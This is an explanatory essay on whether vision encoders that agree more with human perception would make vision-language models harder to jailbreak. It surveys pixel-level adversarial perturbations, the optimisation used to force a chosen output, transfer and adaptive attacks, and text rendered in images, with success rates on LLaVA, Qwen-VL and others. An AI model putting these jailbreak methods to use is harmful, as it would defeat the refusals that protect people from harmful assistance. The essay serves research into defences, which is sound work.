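# Would vision encoders that see more like people make multimodal models harder to jailbreak?

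## How altered images jailbreak a model, and what it means for an encoder to be human-aligned

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text. Developers train VLMs to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a violent crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks work through the image. An attacker changes the pixels of an ordinary photograph by amounts that a person would dismiss as noise, then submits it with the harmful request. The model then answers a request that it refuses when shown the original photograph.

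People and the model react very differently to the same small change in an image, so one possible remedy is to make the model's vision more like human vision. A VLM takes in images through a vision encoder, and researchers can make encoders agree more closely with human judgements about pictures. Whether that would also stop this sort of jailbreak depends on what happens to an image inside a VLM, what the attacker is allowed to change, and what researchers measure when they call an encoder human-aligned.

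### From pixels to an answer

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with red, green and blue intensities between 0 and 255. The vision encoder is a neural network that divides this grid into small square patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each patch. Together, the vectors form the image's embedding. CLIP, the encoder in many VLMs, was trained on 400 million captioned images, according to *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh et al., 2024). Training moved the embedding of each image closer to the embedding of its caption.

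The encoder's vectors have the wrong length for the language model, which works with vectors of its own, one for each word or piece of a word. A connecting layer converts them. In LLaVA, a simple and much-studied open model, this layer began as a single matrix. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, write the whole path as

$$Z_v = g(X_v), \qquad H_v = W Z_v$$

where $X_v$ is the image, $g$ the CLIP encoder, $Z_v$ the embedding, $W$ the matrix and $H_v$ the resulting "visual tokens". In the version of LLaVA-1.5 that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes, the encoder produces 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers, and the connecting layer turns each into a vector of 5,120. From there on the language model handles picture and text alike. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same step in Qwen2.5-VL, a model from Alibaba: the patch vectors enter the context just as word embeddings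 do.

The language model then produces its answer one token at a time. The probability of a whole answer $y$, given the image $x$ and the text prompt $p$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(y \mid x, p) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, p)$$

A refusal is one possible $y$ among many. Safety training raises its probability after a harmful request and is the only safeguard in this basic design, though commercial services may add separate filters.

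Newer models mostly keep the same layout but change the sizes. Google's Gemma 3 takes images of 896 × 896 pixels. Its encoder, a CLIP-like network called SigLIP, divides each image into 4,096 patches. Averaging neighbouring patches then leaves 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026).

Alibaba's Qwen3-VL differs from LLaVA in two ways that matter more here. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), its language model receives features from three levels of the encoder through a separate route, in addition to the usual visual tokens. Its developers also train all the parts together on about two trillion tokens, after a first stage that trains only the connecting layer, whereas LLaVA's encoder stays frozen throughout. A measurement of how human-like an encoder is before it goes into a VLM may therefore no longer hold after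 this training, and it may not cover everything that the language model receives.

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) note in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* that most modern multimodal models still build on a separate vision encoder. Other models feed raw image patches to the language model, whose early layers then do the encoder's job. Extrapolating from smaller models, the researchers predict that this design will catch up with encoder-based models at around $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations of training, about a thousandth of what recent flagship models use, though considerably later on tasks like captioning. If the design spreads, the question will be whether those early layers, rather than an encoder, see like people.

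### What an attacker may change

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, found by optimisation, that makes a model err. Researchers usually define "small" with a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most that any pixel value may change, given as a fraction of 255. With ε = 4/255, a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 116 to 124. The attacker still has roughly $10^{323{,}000}$ permitted images to choose from when the image is 336 × 336 pixels, the input size of the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5, because it has 338,688 pixel values with nine permitted settings for each.

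Among these the attacker looks for the one that is worst for the model. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, write the search as

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L(\theta;\, x + \delta,\, p,\, y)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\delta$ is the change to the pixels and $y$ is the correct answer. The loss $L$ grows as the model gives $y$ a lower probability, and the condition under the maximum keeps the change to each pixel within the budget. There are too many permitted images to try them all, but each step from pixels to answer is differentiable, so an attacker who has the weights can calculate how each pixel affects the loss and gradually improve the perturbation. To get a particular text out of the model, the attacker replaces $y$ with that text and minimizes the loss instead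 of maximizing it.

The budget is a rough model of human perception. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wanted the set of allowed changes to capture which images look alike to people, and they left more comprehensive notions of similarity to future research. The budget matches perception fairly well at 4/255, where Schlarmann and colleagues call attacks imperceptible. Jailbreak studies often allow larger changes. In *MMJ-Bench*, a comparison of jailbreaks and defences, Weng, Xu and colleagues (2025) used budgets of 16/255 and 64/255, and also attacks with no limit. At 64/255, a pixel's value can change by about a quarter of its range. A person would probably notice that, but would see only noise.

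The calculation above requires the model's weights. An attack with full access to the target model is called a white-box attack. An attacker without that access can make the image on an open model and try it on the target, which is called a transfer attack, or query the target many times to estimate the effect of each change.

Altered images transfer unevenly between models. Weng and colleagues optimised images on MiniGPT-4, an open VLM, with perturbations of up to 16/255, and tried them on other models with 200 harmful requests. As judged by GPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to 60.5% of the requests and Qwen-VL to 9.5%. A second automatic judge gave rates of 58.5% and 13%. These rates may overstate the perturbation's effect because they include any harmful answers that the model would have given with an ordinary picture.

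### Hardening a model, and testing whether it worked

Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps its correct output under the worst perturbation within a budget. The standard way to raise it is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on the worst perturbations they can find for it in its current state. Mądry and colleagues express this as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y) \Big]$$

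The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, their network kept 46% accuracy under the strongest white-box attacks they tried and 64% under transfer attacks, which was a large advance in 2017. Such training also tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures.

Schlarmann and colleagues apply the same idea to an encoder alone. They penalise the network $\phi$ for the largest shift in embedding that a perturbation can cause,

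$$\max_{\|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

where $z$ is the altered image and $\phi_{\text{org}}(x)$ is the embedding that the original CLIP gives the unaltered one. This needs no labels. Because the new embeddings stay close to the old ones on ordinary pictures, the hardened encoder can replace CLIP in a finished VLM without any retraining of the rest. Nothing in the formula refers to human judgements, so a hardened encoder and a human-aligned encoder are different things by construction, even if one should turn out to resemble the other.

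Many other defences have looked strong and then failed, usually because they were poorly tested. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Such a defence disrupts the calculation used to find harmful perturbations, for example by adding randomness or a step with no usable derivative, but the perturbations still exist. Standard attacks fail to find them, so the model looks robust. Attacks designed for each defence broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. PixelDefend, one of the seven, had a reported accuracy of 46% under attack, which the new attack cut to 9%. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

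An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the finished defence. Such attacks are hard to do well. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen published defences, even though their developers had already tried adaptive attacks on them.

A recent VLM study shows the same problem in a milder form. Malik and colleagues found that adding random noise to each incoming image raises an unhardened LLaVA's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of hardened models. Much of this gain remains when the attacker knows about the noise and averages over it, but the gain does not extend to a fully white-box adaptive attacker, and they recommend the method only where the attacker lacks that knowledge. Similarly, if an off-the-shelf attack rarely succeeds against an encoder made more human-like, that is little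 evidence of robustness until people have tried hard to break that particular encoder.

### What the attack gets the model to do

Studies of attacks on VLMs report very different kinds of outcomes. One is that the model misperceives the image. In tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 with the original CLIP answered 74.5% of questions correctly on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs. Perturbations of 2/255 cut this to 2.9%, and perturbations of 4/255 cut it to zero.

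An attacker can also make the model produce a sentence of their choice. Schlarmann and colleagues altered a photograph of a busy street, again within 4/255, so that LLaVA responded with an invitation to visit a certain web address. The likely victim is a user who finds the altered picture online and asks an assistant about it. Malik and colleagues found that such targeted attacks succeed nearly every time against LLaVA with an unhardened encoder.

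A jailbreak gets a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) presented the first jailbreaks made by altering an image's pixels, slightly before other groups did, and found that a single altered image could weaken a model's refusals across many kinds of harmful request.

Misperception and jailbreaking require different evidence. Misperception is an error about what the picture shows, so we can check for it by comparing the model's answer with what people see. A jailbreak may involve no such error, since the model could describe the altered photograph correctly and still answer a request it should have refused. Most robustness figures for encoders come from classification, captioning or question answering, so we cannot infer a jailbreak rate directly from them.

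Image jailbreaks also differ in what they put in the image. A pixel-level jailbreak uses an adversarial perturbation, while a visible-content jailbreak uses readable text or subject matter that a person can also see. Weng and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, calling the two types "optimization-based" and "generation-based". The types can overlap, since Hades, one of the methods they test, combines text in the image with an optimised perturbation. Heavy noise at 64/255 is easy to see, but it conveys no message to a person, so it belongs with the pixel-level attacks.

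### What "human-aligned" means for an encoder

A vision encoder is human-aligned if its representations or choices agree with human judgements or brain recordings on some stated measure. The measures vary a lot, and an encoder that does well on one may do poorly on another. This sense of "alignment" is narrower than the usual one in AI safety, which concerns a model's goals and values.

The simplest ones use judgements of similarity. In a two-alternative choice, people see a reference image and two others, and pick the one more like the reference. The encoder's pick is the image whose embedding is closer to the reference's, usually measured by the angle between the vectors. The score is the share of trials on which the encoder and people pick the same image, and guessing would give 50%.

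The odd-one-out task uses three images and no reference image. People pick the image that fits least, and the encoder's pick is the one left over after pairing the two with the most similar embeddings. Random guessing matches people's choices 33% of the time. The highest achievable score is well below 100% because people disagree with each other. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) puts this ceiling at about 67% for THINGS, a large collection of such judgements about pictures of objects.

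They also collected new judgements, including some about broad categories such as animals and plants. A standard image classifier agreed with people on 36% of these, hardly better than chance. They then fine-tuned several encoders on a large set of simulated human judgements, and the tuned versions reached 66 to 69%, above the 62% agreement among people. The tuned encoders can score higher than people because the score counts agreement with the majority's choice, which is more regular than any one person's.

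Before this fine-tuning, the classifier's embeddings of lizards lay near those of some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards, they lay near those of other animals. This change in how the encoder groups things by meaning may or may not affect how it responds to four intensity levels of noise.

Other measures compare encoders with brains. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) used 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a public library for such comparisons. The neural benchmarks use recordings from the visual cortex of primates, from V1, where cortical processing of an image begins, to the inferior temporal cortex, which responds to whole objects. One common method, representational similarity analysis, measures how much the network's activations differ between each pair of images, does the same for the neurons' responses, and checks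 whether the two sets of differences correlate. Another method fits a regression to predict the neurons' responses from the activations and tests it on images left out of the fit.

Then there are measures of whether a model makes the same mistakes as people. Raw agreement would mislead here, since two observers who are both usually right agree most of the time by luck. Error consistency corrects for that:

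$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share one would expect if their errors were independent. Two observers with 80% accuracy each would match on 68% of images by chance alone (0.8² + 0.2²), so an observed match of 68% gives κ = 0. Only agreement beyond that suggests that the same images are hard for both.

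A related idea is cue preference, or which cue decides a model's answer when two conflict. Researchers test it with images such as the outline of a cat filled in with the skin of an elephant. A model with a texture bias tends to answer "elephant", while one with a shape bias goes mostly by the outline, as people do. Brain-Score includes tests of this kind, though Hoak and colleagues list them under "engineering" benchmarks, along with tests on low-contrast and unfamiliar images. They average the neural, behavioural and engineering scores separately, because a single average can give behaviour too much weight relative to the neural data.

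None of these measures tests an encoder under a worst-case perturbation. Each is an average score over images chosen in advance, without a search for the ones on which that particular encoder fails. Even when the images are deliberately distorted, every model gets the same distortions. Adversarial robustness depends on the worst image within the perturbation budget, and that image differs between encoders. Hoak and colleagues, who ask whether more human-like image classifiers are more secure, therefore had to measure robustness separately, using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes both white-box and black-box methods.

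### The question, and three answers to it

More exactly, the question is whether a VLM answers a smaller share of harmful requests when its encoder is replaced with one that scores higher on one of these measures of human alignment. The budget and the requests stay the same, and a white-box attacker adapts to the new encoder. If the share does fall, a second question is whether it is small enough to say that pixel-level jailbreaks have stopped working. For a fair comparison, neither encoder should have had adversarial training that the other lacked, since that training could lower the share regardless of human alignment.

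One view is that more human-like encoders would make jailbreaks harder, because pixel-level jailbreaks exploit patterns that encoders respond to and people ignore, and closing that gap would remove what the attacker relies on. Another view is that agreement with people is the wrong property to improve, because an encoder could match human judgements on every ordinary picture and still have embeddings that a little well-chosen noise can shift a long way. A third view is that a more human-like encoder might help but probably wouldn't be enough, because an attacker can still exploit weaknesses in the connecting layer or the language model, or write the harmful request into the image as text.

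## The case for: pixel-level jailbreaks exploit a gap between machine and human vision

The case for human-aligned encoders starts from a claim about why adversarial perturbations exist. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) argue that the function a network learns from labelled, fixed grids of pixels differs slightly from the one the brain uses to turn a picture into a judgement such as "dog". The two functions agree on nearly every image that anyone thinks to test, but in their view attackers succeed by searching for images on which the functions disagree. Bringing the functions closer together should then leave fewer such images to find.

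They wrote mainly about image classifiers, though they also made altered images that transferred to large VLMs. Applied to pixel-level jailbreaks, the argument has five premises:

1. People see the altered photograph as the same picture as the original. Experiments that show adversarial images to people test this.
2. The encoder gives the two images very different embeddings. Research on fragile features and on texture bias tries to explain why.
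3. The language model receives the image only through the embedding.
4. If the two embeddings were nearly the same, the language model would respond to both images in nearly the same way, and would refuse with the altered photograph whatever it refuses with the original. Jailbreak rates of VLMs with hardened encoders test this premise together with the third.
5. An encoder that agrees more closely with people would give the two images nearly the same embedding. Robustness measurements of human-aligned encoders test this.

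If all five hold, a human-aligned encoder leaves the attacker little to work with.

The third premise is true by design in LLaVA, and in Qwen3-VL too if "the embedding" includes the extra features its language model receives.

The fourth is a matter of degree. Let $\phi(x)$ be everything the encoder passes on, and let $K$ be the most that the log-probability of any answer can change per unit of shift in $\phi(x)$. Then

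$$\big|\log P(y \mid x+\delta,\, p) - \log P(y \mid x,\, p)\big| \;\le\; K\,\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|_2$$

Suppose a VLM gives a harmful answer to the original photograph 0.1% of the time. If the right-hand side is at most 1 for every permitted perturbation, the altered photograph can raise that to at most 0.27%, since a change of 1 in the log-probability multiplies the probability by about 2.7. A better encoder reduces only the shift in the embedding. $K$ depends on the connecting layer and the language model, and if it is large, a small shift may still be enough for a jailbreak.

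Most of the disagreement is about the fifth premise. If "agrees with people" covers every image within the perturbation budget, the premise is nearly true by definition, because people treat all those images as the same picture. But the usual measures of human alignment cover only a fixed set of images, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan note that only an active attack can probe for agreement in all cases. So the useful evidence comes from researchers who made a network more like a human or animal visual system and then attacked it.

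### Does the brain show that it can be done?

The brain's ability to recognise objects gave researchers good reason to think a program could do it too, long before any program did. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) extend this "existence proof" to security. If the human brain resists some class of adversarial examples, then a mechanism for resisting them exists, and engineers can hope to build something similar. If the brain is fooled by them too, they suggest that researchers should perhaps put less effort into robust models and more into systems that stay secure despite having fragile parts. Their experiment found that adversarial images do influence people who see them for about 70 milliseconds.

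Given more time, people still recognise a photograph under noise that changes a classifier's answer. This is weaker evidence that human vision resists attack than it seems, because nobody has access to the brain's equivalent of a network's weights. Attacks on people are therefore designed on other models and transferred, and networks also withstand transferred attacks better than attacks designed using their own weights.

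In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) came closer to a white-box attack on a brain. They recorded from 21 sites in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex and fitted a network to predict each site's response. They then calculated the small image changes that should alter the predicted response most, and showed the altered images to the monkey. They repeated the process over six days, refitting the network to the new recordings. Between the second day and the sixth, the effect of their smallest perturbations grew by a factor of 2.7.

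The size of a perturbation here is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, with intensities running from 0 to 1. A perturbation of size 1 is barely noticeable. Spread evenly over a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, it changes each colour value by about two-thirds of a level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Even this changed the responses of the monkey's neurons. With perturbations of size 10, pictures from the category a site normally responded to least produced about 310 spikes per second, more than the 216 produced by unaltered pictures from the category it responded to most.

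The monkey's sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in a standard image classifier, which fits the idea that brains have a kind of robustness worth copying. But units in adversarially trained classifiers were slightly less sensitive than the monkey's sites. The sites' true sensitivity is also probably higher than measured, because Guo and colleagues attacked them through an imperfect model. Matching these neurons more closely might therefore make an encoder no more robust than adversarial training already does.

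These findings all concern single sites, though, and the monkey may well have gone on seeing a dog. A brain could combine many sensitive neurons into a stable percept. If so, the existence proof still holds, but the mechanism is how the brain uses these responses, and researchers who fit networks to the responses alone may fail to copy it.

### Networks guided by mouse and monkey brains

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, used recordings from thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice that were looking at greyscale photographs. Responses to a single viewing are noisy, so they fitted a model to predict them and used its predictions to calculate how similarly the neurons respond to each pair of photographs. They then trained a small standard classifier, ResNet18, on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, with a penalty for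 judging similarity differently from the mice:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \left[\operatorname{arctanh} S^{\text{CNN}}_{ij} - \operatorname{arctanh} S^{\text{neural}}_{ij}\right]^2$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the similarity, from −1 to 1, between the responses to images $i$ and $j$ in the network or in the mice, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Under the heaviest random noise, the mouse-guided network classified about 50% of images correctly, against about 20% for an ordinary network. Its advantage against attacks was much smaller. For each test image, Li and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that changed the network's answer. The median rose from 0.0025 for the ordinary network to 0.0034 for the mouse-guided one, or from about 0.6 to 0.9 of an intensity level. When they shuffled the mouse similarities among the image pairs, the median still reached 0.003, so more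 than half of the gain did not depend on correct information about how mice see. They report 0.029 for an adversarially trained network, over eight times the mouse-guided figure, but note that such networks do worse against types of perturbation not used in training.

Two later papers also improved robustness. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) used a similar penalty that needs no large-scale neural recordings. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness* (2024) trained models on human brain activity, recorded as electrical signals at the scalp, and found small improvements.

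The best-known model in this line of research simulates part of the monkey visual system inside the network. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) first compared 30 image classifiers with recordings from 102 neurons in macaque V1. Classifiers that predicted the neurons' responses better also kept more of their accuracy under very weak white-box attacks. The correlation was 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained classifiers, which predicted V1 better than any of the others. That supports a link between brain-likeness and robustness, but because adversarial training uses no brain data, it also suggests that training for robustness can make a classifier more brain-like.

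They then built VOneNet, which replaces the first layers of a classifier with a simulation of V1. A bank of fixed filters responds to stripes of particular widths and angles, in proportions that match measurements of real neurons. Simulated "simple" and "complex" cells process the filters' output, and the simulation adds random noise to each cell, with more noise where the response is stronger, as in a monkey's cortex. The rest of the network learns from labelled photographs in the usual way. Dapello and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

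| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under white-box attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet50 | 75.6% | 16.4% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet50 | 62.4% | 52.3% |
| ResNet50 with simulated V1 | 71.7% | 51.1% |
| ResNet50 with simulated V1, without the noise | 74.3% | 20.5% |

VOneNet nearly matched adversarial training under attack and lost much less accuracy on unaltered images. But removing the simulated noise eliminates most of its robustness, cutting accuracy under attack from 51.1% to 20.5%. Dapello and colleagues acknowledge that the versions with and without noise predict V1 responses about equally well, so similarity to V1, at least as they measured it, cannot explain the drop.

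Noise can also hide a model's weaknesses from an attack, so Dapello and colleagues took precautions, such as averaging ten noisy calculations at each step. The network kept more than half of its gain when they switched the noise off for the attack and the test, which suggests that training with noise made the later layers rely on more robust patterns. Adding the same noise to an ordinary ResNet50 gave less than half of the full improvement, so the filters also contribute. Reviewers for NeurIPS, the conference that published the work, still had some concerns about how it assessed robustness.

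The size of the attacks also matters. Dapello and colleagues' results under attack are averages over several kinds of perturbation, and the attacks that limited the change to each pixel value allowed at most 1/255, far below the budgets common in jailbreak studies. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, put the simulated V1 in front of a small classifier and attacked it on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255. Its accuracy fell to 9.5%, about the level of random guessing, while an adversarially trained classifier kept 31.5%.

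Su and Kempe then replaced the simulated V1 with plain random noise and a wavelet transform, a fixed mathematical operation that splits an image into patterns of different sizes. Neither uses measurements from monkeys. One version kept 20.7% accuracy under the same attack, and its accuracy on unaltered images was close to that of the V1 model (56.3% against 58.7%). VOneNet's robustness may therefore come from the combination of filtering and noise, with the resemblance to a monkey's cortex adding little.

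Hoak and colleagues had a related problem when they compared human alignment and robustness. They had to leave out all seven VOneNet models because AutoAttack would not run on them, and they suspect that earlier studies overestimated the models' robustness. The failure to run doesn't show how robust the models are, and Su and Kempe did get AutoAttack to run on their smaller version. But it left that version with 27.6% accuracy, while a simpler attack adapted to the noise left it with only 9.5%. AutoAttack is supposed to be the stronger attack, so the noise probably made it less effective. Su and Kempe judge the robustness of the V1 models to be slight but genuine, which seems right for 8/255, though the benefit may be considerable at 1/255.

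Researchers have since modelled other parts of the visual system. In 2023 Dapello and other colleagues fine-tuned networks to match recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex, and reported that the networks became more robust and made more human-like choices. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) adds a simulation of the processing that happens before signals reach the cortex.

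### A defence modelled on eye movements

Fort and Lakshminarayanan based their defence on human vision but used no brain recordings. People's eyes constantly make small involuntary jumps, and how blurred an object looks depends on where its image falls on the retina. A person therefore recognises a cat from a stream of slightly different views, whereas a classifier usually gets one sharp, still image. Their defence turns each CIFAR image into a stack of four copies, at resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels, with random noise, shifts and changes of contrast and colour. The classifier learns to label the whole stack.

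The defence also combines predictions from several layers of the network by voting. When a perturbation makes the final layer label a dog as a car, the middle-layer features often still indicate a dog. Voting reduces the influence of any single very confident layer, so an attacker has to fool many layers at once.

Under AutoAttack at 8/255, Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. These results matched or beat those of the best adversarially trained models, though they used no adversarial training. When they optimised an image against the defended model with no limit on the changes, recognisable features of the target class appeared instead of noise. They proposed that a model whose adversarial images usually make sense to people will also be robust.

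In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence from its public code and designed an attack around its randomness and voting rule. The attack cut accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. Some, but not all, of the small perturbations that defeated the model looked meaningful to people. The model had the human-like property that Fort and Lakshminarayanan sought, at least under large changes, but small changes still fooled it easily. Zhang and colleagues accept that comparisons with human vision can help researchers think of defences, but they call such arguments "by no means a trustworthy signal of robustness".

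## Two cases against: agreement is not stability, and the encoder is not the only way in

The defence modelled on eye movements behaved much as people do under large changes to an image but still failed under small ones. This can happen because agreement with people and robustness are different quantities, and high agreement does not guarantee any minimum level of robustness.

A separate objection would apply even if developers had a perfectly human-like encoder. Refusals come from the language model, and an image that the encoder reads correctly can still get the language model to comply with a harmful request.

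### An average and a minimum

Take the two-alternative choice, and let $a_\phi(x)$ be 1 if the encoder $\phi$ makes the same pick as people for the reference image $x$, and 0 otherwise. Human alignment is the average of this over a set $D$ of ordinary trials. Robustness takes the worst permitted perturbation of each reference image first, and averages afterwards:

$$A(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[a_\phi(x)\big], \qquad R_\varepsilon(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} a_\phi(x+\delta)\Big]$$

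$R_\varepsilon$ can never exceed $A$, because the attacker can always leave the image unchanged. But it can be much lower, and an encoder could have $A$ = 100% and $R_\varepsilon$ = 0. DreamSim, a similarity measure that combines three encoders and is tuned on human judgements, comes close to this. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) report that its agreement with people falls from 96.2% to 0.5% under perturbations of 4/255.

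A single linear unit shows how agreement and stability can differ. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has $n$ = 150,528 values. Suppose the unit computes a weighted sum of these values, where some weights are $w$ and the rest are $-w$.

Random noise that raises or lowers each value by ε with equal probability typically shifts the output by about $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}\,w$, or 388 εw, because most of the effects cancel. An attacker who knows the weights can instead raise the values with positive weights and lower the others, also by ε. Then nothing cancels, and the output shifts by $\varepsilon n w$, or 150,528 εw, which is 388 times as much.

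The chance that random noise produces even a tenth of the attacker's shift is below 1 in $10^{326}$, so testing the unit on noisy images would not reveal the problem, however many images one used. Li and Brendel's mouse-guided classifier had a milder version of this gap. Its advantage was large under random noise but small under attack.

Tests on ordinary photographs don't help either. Suppose the unit gives the right output on 10,000 test photographs. One could still change its weights in at least 140,528 independent directions without affecting its output on any of those photographs. Large changes in those directions would make the attacker's maximum shift, $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, as large as one likes without changing the unit's agreement score.

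This proves only that agreement doesn't guarantee stability. Real encoders are roughly linear only over small enough changes to the input, and training doesn't optimize their weights for fragility. Human-aligned encoders could still be more robust on average.

### What a guarantee would require

One way to get a guarantee is to limit how fast the embedding can change. An encoder $f$ is $L$-Lipschitz if, for every image and every perturbation,

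$$\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

where $\|\delta\|_2$ is the length of the perturbation, measured as in the monkey experiment.

Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, built a similarity measure with $L$ = 1. They assembled a network from layers that each provably obey the limit, trained it to reproduce DreamSim's embeddings, and then fine-tuned it on human choices. Suppose the network judges the reference image to be closer to $x_1$ than to $x_0$, and the two distances differ by a margin $M$. Then no perturbation shorter than

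$$r = \frac{M}{\|f(x_0) - f(x_1)\|_2}$$

can reverse its choice. This holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet, which no experiment could show.

But the guarantee covers only very small perturbations. One version of LipSim agreed with people on 82.9% of unaltered trials, well below DreamSim. On 66.4% of trials, its choice was correct and guaranteed not to change under any perturbation of length 36/255. At length 108/255, the share fell to 23.5%. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, a perturbation of length 108/255 changes each value by little more than a quarter of an intensity level. A budget of 4/255 per value allows perturbations about fourteen times as long.

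For longer perturbations, researchers have to test LipSim by attacking it, as they would any other model, and the results depend on the attack. Ghazanfari and colleagues reported 61.8% agreement at length 3. Croce and colleagues attacked three versions of LipSim at the same length and found agreement between 26.5% and 53.1%.

In a VLM, a Lipschitz limit on the encoder would combine with $K$, the sensitivity of the connecting layer and language model:

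$$\big|\log P(y \mid x+\delta,\,p) - \log P(y \mid x,\,p)\big| \;\le\; K L\,\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

For a 336 × 336 image and a budget of 4/255, $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ is about 9.1. Keeping the change in log-probability below 1 would require the product $KL$ to be below 0.11. A score for agreement with people does not measure $K$ or $L$.

*Retention Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2024) proposes a certificate for jailbreaks themselves. The method generates many variations of an image, has a classifier rate how toxic the VLM's answers are, and converts the average rating into a perturbation length within which the answers should stay non-toxic. This guarantee is weaker than LipSim's, because an average over samples can limit the worst case only under some assumption about how smoothly the model's output varies. The formula also cannot certify a length above 1.25, even for a model with perfect ratings.

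### Harmful images that the encoder reads correctly

The second case against begins with visible-content jailbreaks. In some, the attacker writes the harmful request inside the image and types a harmless-sounding instruction to go with it. In others, the image shows the harmful subject so that the typed text doesn't have to name it. A more human-like encoder would not prevent either kind, because both depend on the model seeing what a person would see.

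Weng and colleagues compared visible-content and pixel-level attacks on six open VLMs, all now old. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that succeeded, as judged by GPT-4 and by a classifier from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

| What the attacker puts in the image | Success, judged by GPT-4 | Success, judged by the HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The request as text | 51.7% | 25.1% |
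| A picture of the subject, with text | 39.1% | 22.2% |
| Picture, text and an optimised perturbation | 54.1% | 26.4% |
| A perturbation of up to 16/255 | 41.5% | 36.5% |
| A perturbation with no limit | 44.1% | 39.8% |

Which kind of attack looks more dangerous depends on whether GPT-4 or the classifier judges the responses. Weng and colleagues suggest that VLMs often describe an image's harmful content without doing what the request asks, and that GPT-4 counts such descriptions as harmful while the classifier may not. If a jailbreak means complying with the request, the classifier's figures are probably the better guide, and by those figures the pixel-level attacks look more dangerous on these models.

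The models differed more than the averages suggest. GPT-4 judged that rendered text worked on Qwen-VL for 85.5% of requests, while no purely pixel-level attack exceeded 9.5%. MiniGPT-4 was much less vulnerable to rendered text because it misunderstood the task and replied that it could not generate images. InstructBLIP often just repeated the words in the picture. Weng and colleagues conclude that VLMs that understand images better are more vulnerable to visible-content attacks. If so, a better encoder might reduce pixel-level jailbreaks but increase those that use visible content.

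Their evidence for this is thin, though. LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 have the same score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability, yet attacks using rendered text succeeded on 84% of requests to LLaVA-1.5 and 45% of requests to LLaVA-1.6.

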